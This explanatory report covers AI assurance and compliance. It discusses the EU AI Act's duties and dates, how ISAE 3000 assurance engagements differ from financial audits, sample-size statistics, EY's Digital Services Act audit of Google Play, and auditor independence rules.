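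### The legal steps and who signs

A company's duties depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in the course of its work. A provider of a high-risk system has to:

1. set up a quality management system, with procedures for design, testing, data and incidents
2. write technical documentation that shows how the system meets the Act's requirements
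3. put the system through a conformity assessment
4. sign an EU declaration of conformity and add the CE marking

For most uses on the Act's Annex III list, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its quality management system, technical documentation and development process against the Act. Within Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, may need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. The provider of a biometric system can still choose to assess itself if it fully applies the relevant harmonised standards. AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure in the law for that product, which may involve a notified body.

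An EY report that compares a system with the Act's requirements is a conformity assessment in the broad sense that EY and ACCA use, but it does not complete step three. The provider must carry out that assessment itself, or have a notified body do it where the law requires one, and the provider signs the declaration. The provider may use EY's findings as evidence, but still answers to the authorities if they are wrong.

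EY does not claim on its CertifyPoint or AI Act pages that any EY entity is a notified body under the Act. The brochure does list the Act among CertifyPoint's "areas of experience", which a buyer could mistake for an official designation. Buyers can check the Commission's NANDO database, which lists notified bodies and the types of system they may assess. A recruitment tool doesn't need a notified body because the provider does its own assessment.

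### ISO/IEC 42001 and the presumption of conformity

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. That presumption comes from following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies develop at the Commission's request and the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

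The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems so far, EN 18286, on quality management for AI providers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard to support the Act. The Official Journal published the reference to it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). EN 18286 covers only the quality management system, so a provider still has to show by other means that its AI system is, for example, accurate enough.

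The inventory, risk assessments and supplier checks that a company completes for ISO/IEC 42001 also help it prepare for the AI Act. But a provider mainly concerned with the AI Act should ask EY to map the work to EN 18286 as well. A company that only uses AI tools does not need EN 18286, though it may want ISO/IEC 42001 to reassure its customers.

### Current dates and outdated advice

Missing standards were one reason why the European Union postponed the main rules for high-risk systems.

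| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions, such as social scoring; duties on staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that creates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August |
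| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems on the Annex III list, such as recruitment tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices |

If a high-risk system was on the EU market before its date in the table, the rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the supplier can sell more copies of the same model under the exemption. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The amendment also softened the literacy duty, so companies must now support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level.

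EY has not always kept its own pages up to date with the law. In a copy from September 2025, its Swiss page *EU AI Act readiness* still gave the end of 2023 as the expected date for the Act's adoption. It also listed fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, which came from the draft. By then the final Act was more than a year old, and its maximum fines were €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. A company relying on the Swiss page would have underestimated the maximum fine for prohibited practices and overestimated it for most other breaches.

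The newer maturity page is better but still misleading. EY writes that the Act has taken effect and presents its requirements on human oversight, data governance and risk management as already binding on organisations that use AI. Most of these requirements concern high-risk systems, do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and fall more heavily on providers than on users. Outdated marketing does not prove that EY's paid advice is outdated. A client can ask EY to state in the report which version of the Act it used and on what date.

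### The invented employer under the Act

If the employer with the CV-screening tool recruits in the EU, it is a deployer, because it bought the tool and uses it under the supplier's name. The supplier therefore has to write the technical documentation, assess conformity and sign the declaration. The employer's duties are lighter. It must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

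The employer would become a provider, and take on all four of the provider's steps, if it put its own brand on the tool or substantially modified it. Retraining the tool on the employer's past hiring decisions might count as a substantial modification, depending on whether the supplier planned for it in its own assessment. EY's maturity assessment could be very useful if it covers what the employer has done to the tool since buying it.

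Under the exemption for older systems, the high-risk rules may not apply to either company, even after December 2027, if the supplier put this model on the EU market in 2026 and never significantly changes its design. The employer needs to know when the supplier first sold the model and which updates are significant enough that they could end the exemption, but its score of 1 for third-party risk suggests that it has no reliable way to find out. Discrimination and data protection law apply throughout.

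The amended Act may also help the employer investigate the gap between the tool's selection rates. It allows deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. The employer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. It must not transmit the data to other parties or let them access it. It is unclear whether an outside assessor counts as one of those parties, so the employer should get legal advice before giving EY applicants' ethnicity data to test.

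## How an AI assurance report differs from a statutory financial audit

An assurance report is the closest document EY can produce about a company's AI to a financial audit opinion. The same firm may sign both, after following similar steps and using similar language. But law and accounting standards determine most of what goes into a financial audit, while the parties to an AI engagement have to decide much of this themselves.

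| | Statutory financial audit | AI assurance engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Company or securities law requires it | Usually voluntary, though some laws require similar work |
| Who appoints the auditor | Shareholders, or the board's audit committee | Whoever commissions the work, usually management |
| Subject matter | Financial statements | Whatever the parties agree, such as a management system or a set of controls |
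| Criteria | Accounting rules, such as IFRS or US GAAP | A standard, a law or the company's own benchmarks |
| Governing standard | International Standards on Auditing or national equivalents | ISAE 3000 (Revised) or the US attestation standards |
| Level of assurance | Reasonable | Reasonable or limited |
| Publication | With the accounts | If a law requires it or the contract allows it |
| Public inspection | Audit regulators inspect a selection of audits | Usually outside those inspections |
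| Liability to those who rely on it | Depends on national law | Depends heavily on the contract, which may cap damages and exclude outsiders |

The legal mandate affects which reports outsiders see. A company that expects a bad opinion on its accounts must still have them audited, whereas one that buys voluntary AI assurance can leave a troublesome system out of scope or end the engagement before EY reports, and its customers might never know.

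Financial auditors can also measure errors in a common unit, money. If a company overstates its revenue by £2 million, the auditor can compare that sum with the total error that would mislead a reader of the accounts. Nobody has agreed how many wrongly rejected job applicants would make a recruitment tool's errors material, so the parties to an AI assurance engagement have to choose a threshold each time.

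The table simplifies the question of liability. Under English case law, a company's auditor generally owes a duty to the company and its shareholders as a body, and an outsider who buys shares relying on the accounts may have no claim. US securities law gives investors more ways to sue.

The word "assurance" also has a looser meaning in AI research. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use it for constructive work throughout a system's life and reserve "audit" for checks that mostly come after deployment. Their method scores a system's maturity and recommends improvements. Accountants would classify much of this work as advice, and they treat an audit as one kind of assurance engagement.

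### How an ISAE 3000 engagement works

Practitioners already use ISAE 3000 (Revised) for sustainability reports, internal controls and regulatory compliance. If the supplier of a CV-screening tool commissioned the engagement that EY uses as its example, an evaluation of an AI management system against ISO/IEC 42001, it would go roughly as follows:

1. **Acceptance.** EY checks that it has no conflict of interest and that its team understands AI management systems. It also checks that the criteria are suitable and that it can get the evidence.
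2. **Terms.** The supplier and EY agree on the scope, the level of assurance, the date or period, and the intended readers.
3. **Planning.** EY studies the management system, decides what kind of failing would matter to those readers, and looks for the places where one is most likely.
4. **Evidence.** EY questions staff, watches them work, inspects records and repeats some of the supplier's checks. It might take several AI tools and trace each from its risk assessment to its approval.
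5. **Evaluation.** EY considers whether the failings it found are material, separately or together. It also asks management to confirm important facts in writing.
6. **Conclusion.** EY writes a report with its conclusion and the basis for it.

In an attestation engagement, the supplier evaluates its own system and EY examines the result. In a direct engagement, EY does the evaluation. The supplier remains responsible for the system in both cases.

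### Reasonable and limited conclusions

A reasonable assurance conclusion is a positive statement. For the supplier, it might read, "In our opinion, the AI management system conformed, in all material respects, with ISO/IEC 42001 on 30 June 2026."

In a limited assurance conclusion, the practitioner says only that they found no reason to believe there was a material problem: "Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the AI management system did not conform, in all material respects, with ISO/IEC 42001 on 30 June 2026." How reassuring this is depends on how thoroughly the practitioner looked, so the reader needs to study the summary of the work. A practitioner who did little more than interview managers would be less likely to find a problem.

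In the US, practitioners use the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). An "examination" gives reasonable assurance and a "review" gives limited assurance. The AICPA does not allow reviews of internal control or of compliance with laws, so a US client who wants a conclusion on either needs an examination.

### What 60 clean tests show

Suppose an employer requires a recruiter to approve every rejection by its CV-screening tool. A practitioner picks 60 rejections at random and finds an approval for each one. If the control fails at a rate p, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 4.9%. The practitioner can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 4.9%. If the tool rejects 10,000 people a year, nearly 490 of those rejections could still lack approval.

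The calculation depends on random sampling and would mean very little if the employer chose the 60 cases. It also doesn't show whether the tool was right to reject anyone, because the recruiter could have approved 60 bad decisions.

EY uses samples of about this size. In its work for Google, described below, it sometimes expands a sample to 60 items when it has only one control to test or relies only on direct tests of compliance. When it has evidence from several controls or other tests, it may test no more than 25 items, even from a large population. If none of the 25 fail, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 11.3%. If one fails and EY considers the failure random, it tests at least 15 more. One failure in 40 items gives almost the same upper limit. These percentages are not EY's own estimates, because EY combines the samples with other evidence, but they show how little a small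 sample can establish by itself.

### How to check a report

Suppose the supplier sends its assurance report to an employer that is thinking of buying the tool. The employer should check six things, in this order:

1. **Scope.** Does the report cover the tool, or only the way the supplier manages its AI?
2. **Date or period.** A report on one day cannot show that controls worked all year. The supplier may also have changed the tool since then.
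3. **Criteria.** Who wrote the benchmarks, and would the employer accept them?
4. **Level.** Is the assurance reasonable or limited, and did the practitioner qualify the conclusion?
5. **Exclusions.** These may include the very thing the employer wants to know, such as whether the rankings are accurate.
6. **Permitted users.** If the report is only for the supplier and a regulator, the employer may have no claim against the practitioner if it turns out to be wrong.

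If the scope is wrong, the employer can stop there and ask for different evidence.

### EY's opinion on Google Play

EY does not appear to have published an assurance opinion on an AI model itself. The closest public examples come from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission's rules for these audits, on EUR-Lex, allow tests that include checks of algorithmic systems.

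EY has audited five Google services, including YouTube. The first YouTube report is Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024). Google (2025) published EY's second report on its app store, Google Play, covering June 2024 to May 2025. For that audit, EY followed ISAE 3000 (Revised) and the AICPA standards and aimed for reasonable assurance. More than 70 people worked on it. The audit is annual, so a newer report may be available.

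EY did examine some of the algorithms. For advertising, its team read the production code and inspected the list of data categories that Google's systems may use to target people. Google's lawyers confirmed that they had reviewed the list for compliance with the ban on targeting by sensitive data. For recommendations, EY changed a user's settings, compared the results before and after, and found that the settings affected them. It also checked the source code to see whether users could delete their profiles entirely.

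Google must also tell users which factors matter most in its recommendations, and why. EY checked that the explanation was available, that suitable staff had approved it, and that nothing it saw suggested other main factors. The procedures EY lists for this duty do not include measuring how much each factor affects the recommendations.

EY's opinion on Google Play was "qualified (negative)", meaning that the service had complied in all material respects except for the failings EY described. In one test of 30 decisions on reports of illegal content, Google Play had not told the sender how to challenge the outcome in two cases. That 6.7% error rate exceeded the 5% that EY treated as material. Google Play had also been too slow to tell app developers and others the results of their appeals in June 2024. Google fixed this the following month, but the conclusion was still negative because the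 duty had to be met for at least 95% of the year.

Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) gives the totals for all five services:

| EY's conclusion | Number of obligations |
|---|---|
| Positive | 305 |
| Positive with comments | 26 |
| Negative | 21 |
| Total | 352 |

Google says it had already dealt with 18 of the 21 negative findings. Each service still received a negative overall opinion because EU rules require one if any conclusion is negative. Google objects that this hides a compliance rate of 94%. The objection is fair, but the 94% is also a poor measure of compliance because it gives a working contact page the same weight as an assessment of risks to society.

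KPMG, another of the four largest accounting networks, found in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) that 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion. Auditors responded differently to open investigations by the European Commission. X received a negative overall opinion, while Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. A year earlier, Meta (2024) had announced that over 90% of its audit conclusions showed full compliance. The methods also varied. KPMG counted 17 reports from 2024 that used ISAE 3000, but those on X and Wikimedia did not.

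In its report on Google Play's compliance with the Digital Services Act, EY gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems" and did not examine all of them. The report therefore supports a conclusion about compliance, but not about whether Google Play's recommendations are accurate, fair or safe.

Google also wrote many of the benchmarks. It defined "timely" handling of reports of illegal content as processing at least 80% of them within ten business days, with exceptions. EY judged whether such benchmarks were reasonable, but its professional standards did not allow it to write its own.

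Anyone can read the report, but EY wrote it for Google's Irish company, the European Commission and the Irish regulator. EY accepts no responsibility to other readers, and Google must cover EY's costs if disclosure of the report leads to claims from them. Under the contract, damages cannot exceed the fees Google paid in the previous 12 months for the services that caused the loss, except in cases such as fraud. Google blacked out the fee in the public version, so outsiders cannot tell how high the cap is.

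### What EY may sell to its audit clients

Auditor independence rules mainly protect the financial audit, and they restrict what else an EY firm can sell to the same client.

- **US:** Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules bar auditors from acting as a client's management, taking over its internal audit, or building systems that produce significant information for its accounts. The client's audit committee must approve permitted services in advance.
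- **EU:** For listed companies, banks and insurers, the law bans a longer list of services, including the design of internal controls over financial information. It also caps fees for permitted non-audit services at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years.
- **International:** The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) publishes a code of ethics that many countries adopt or adapt. For audit clients of significant public interest, it bars non-assurance services that might lead the firm to review its own work as part of the audit.

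These rules would probably stop EY from building an AI model that estimates loan losses for a bank it audits. Advice on a recruitment tool is less directly connected to the accounts, so EY would have to look at the details. None of the rules is a general ban on selling assurance to an audit client. EY audits Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose audit committee approved the DSA work in advance.

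A company can buy far more services from EY if EY does not audit its accounts, which makes self-review a greater risk. Suppose EY advises on an AI inventory, installs its Digital Trust Platform to maintain the inventory, and then offers assurance that it is complete. If EY missed a type of system when it designed the inventory, its assurance team might overlook the same gap or hesitate to report a colleague's mistake. The ethics code also requires independence for assurance work outside the financial audit, but its restrictions focus on the subject of the report. Using a separate team may reduce the self-review risk, but if EY has designed the controls, the client should get assurance from another firm.

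The DSA is stricter. It bars an auditor from selling the platform non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. The Commission's rules, published on EUR-Lex, also require subcontractors to be independent. A company that buys voluntary AI assurance could write similar terms into its contract.

### The dispute over accountants' role

EY's case for accountants is based on competence, objectivity and professional accountability. Accountants already have standards for evidence, a code of ethics and bodies that can discipline them. An AI testing company may have better engineers but no equivalent obligations. The case is strongest for governance and controls, where the work resembles what accountants already do.

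Critics often object that accountants would be applying untested criteria. Kim and colleagues report that most approaches to evaluating AI lack evidence that they are usable and effective. Their own early evidence comes from two systems and six expert interviews. ISAE 3000 addresses only part of the criticism, because it allows a practitioner to reject criteria that are too vague but does not require proof that a company that meets the criteria will cause less harm.

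Another objection is that the client pays EY. Clients pay for financial audits too, but shareholders, audit committees and regulators give those audits more protection. EY did give negative opinions on all five services it audited for Google, a large client, but Google was legally required to have the audit. A published negative conclusion from a voluntary engagement would be more reassuring.

Critics also doubt accountants' technical depth. The qualifications EY lists for its Google team cover accounting, law, privacy and information security, but none is specifically in machine learning. EY says the team's leaders have experience auditing algorithms, and ISAE 3000 allows practitioners to use outside experts. A client should ask who will test the model and what they have tested before.

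In June 2022, the SEC fined Ernst & Young LLP, the US firm that later signed the Google Play report, $100 million. Some of its audit staff had cheated on exams, including the ethics exam for accountants, and the firm had withheld evidence of this from the SEC's investigators. EY admitted the facts. Many AI testing companies have no regulator that could impose such a fine, so EY is arguably more accountable than they are. But that accountability depends on someone checking the work, and regulators who inspect financial audits do not routinely look at AI assurance.
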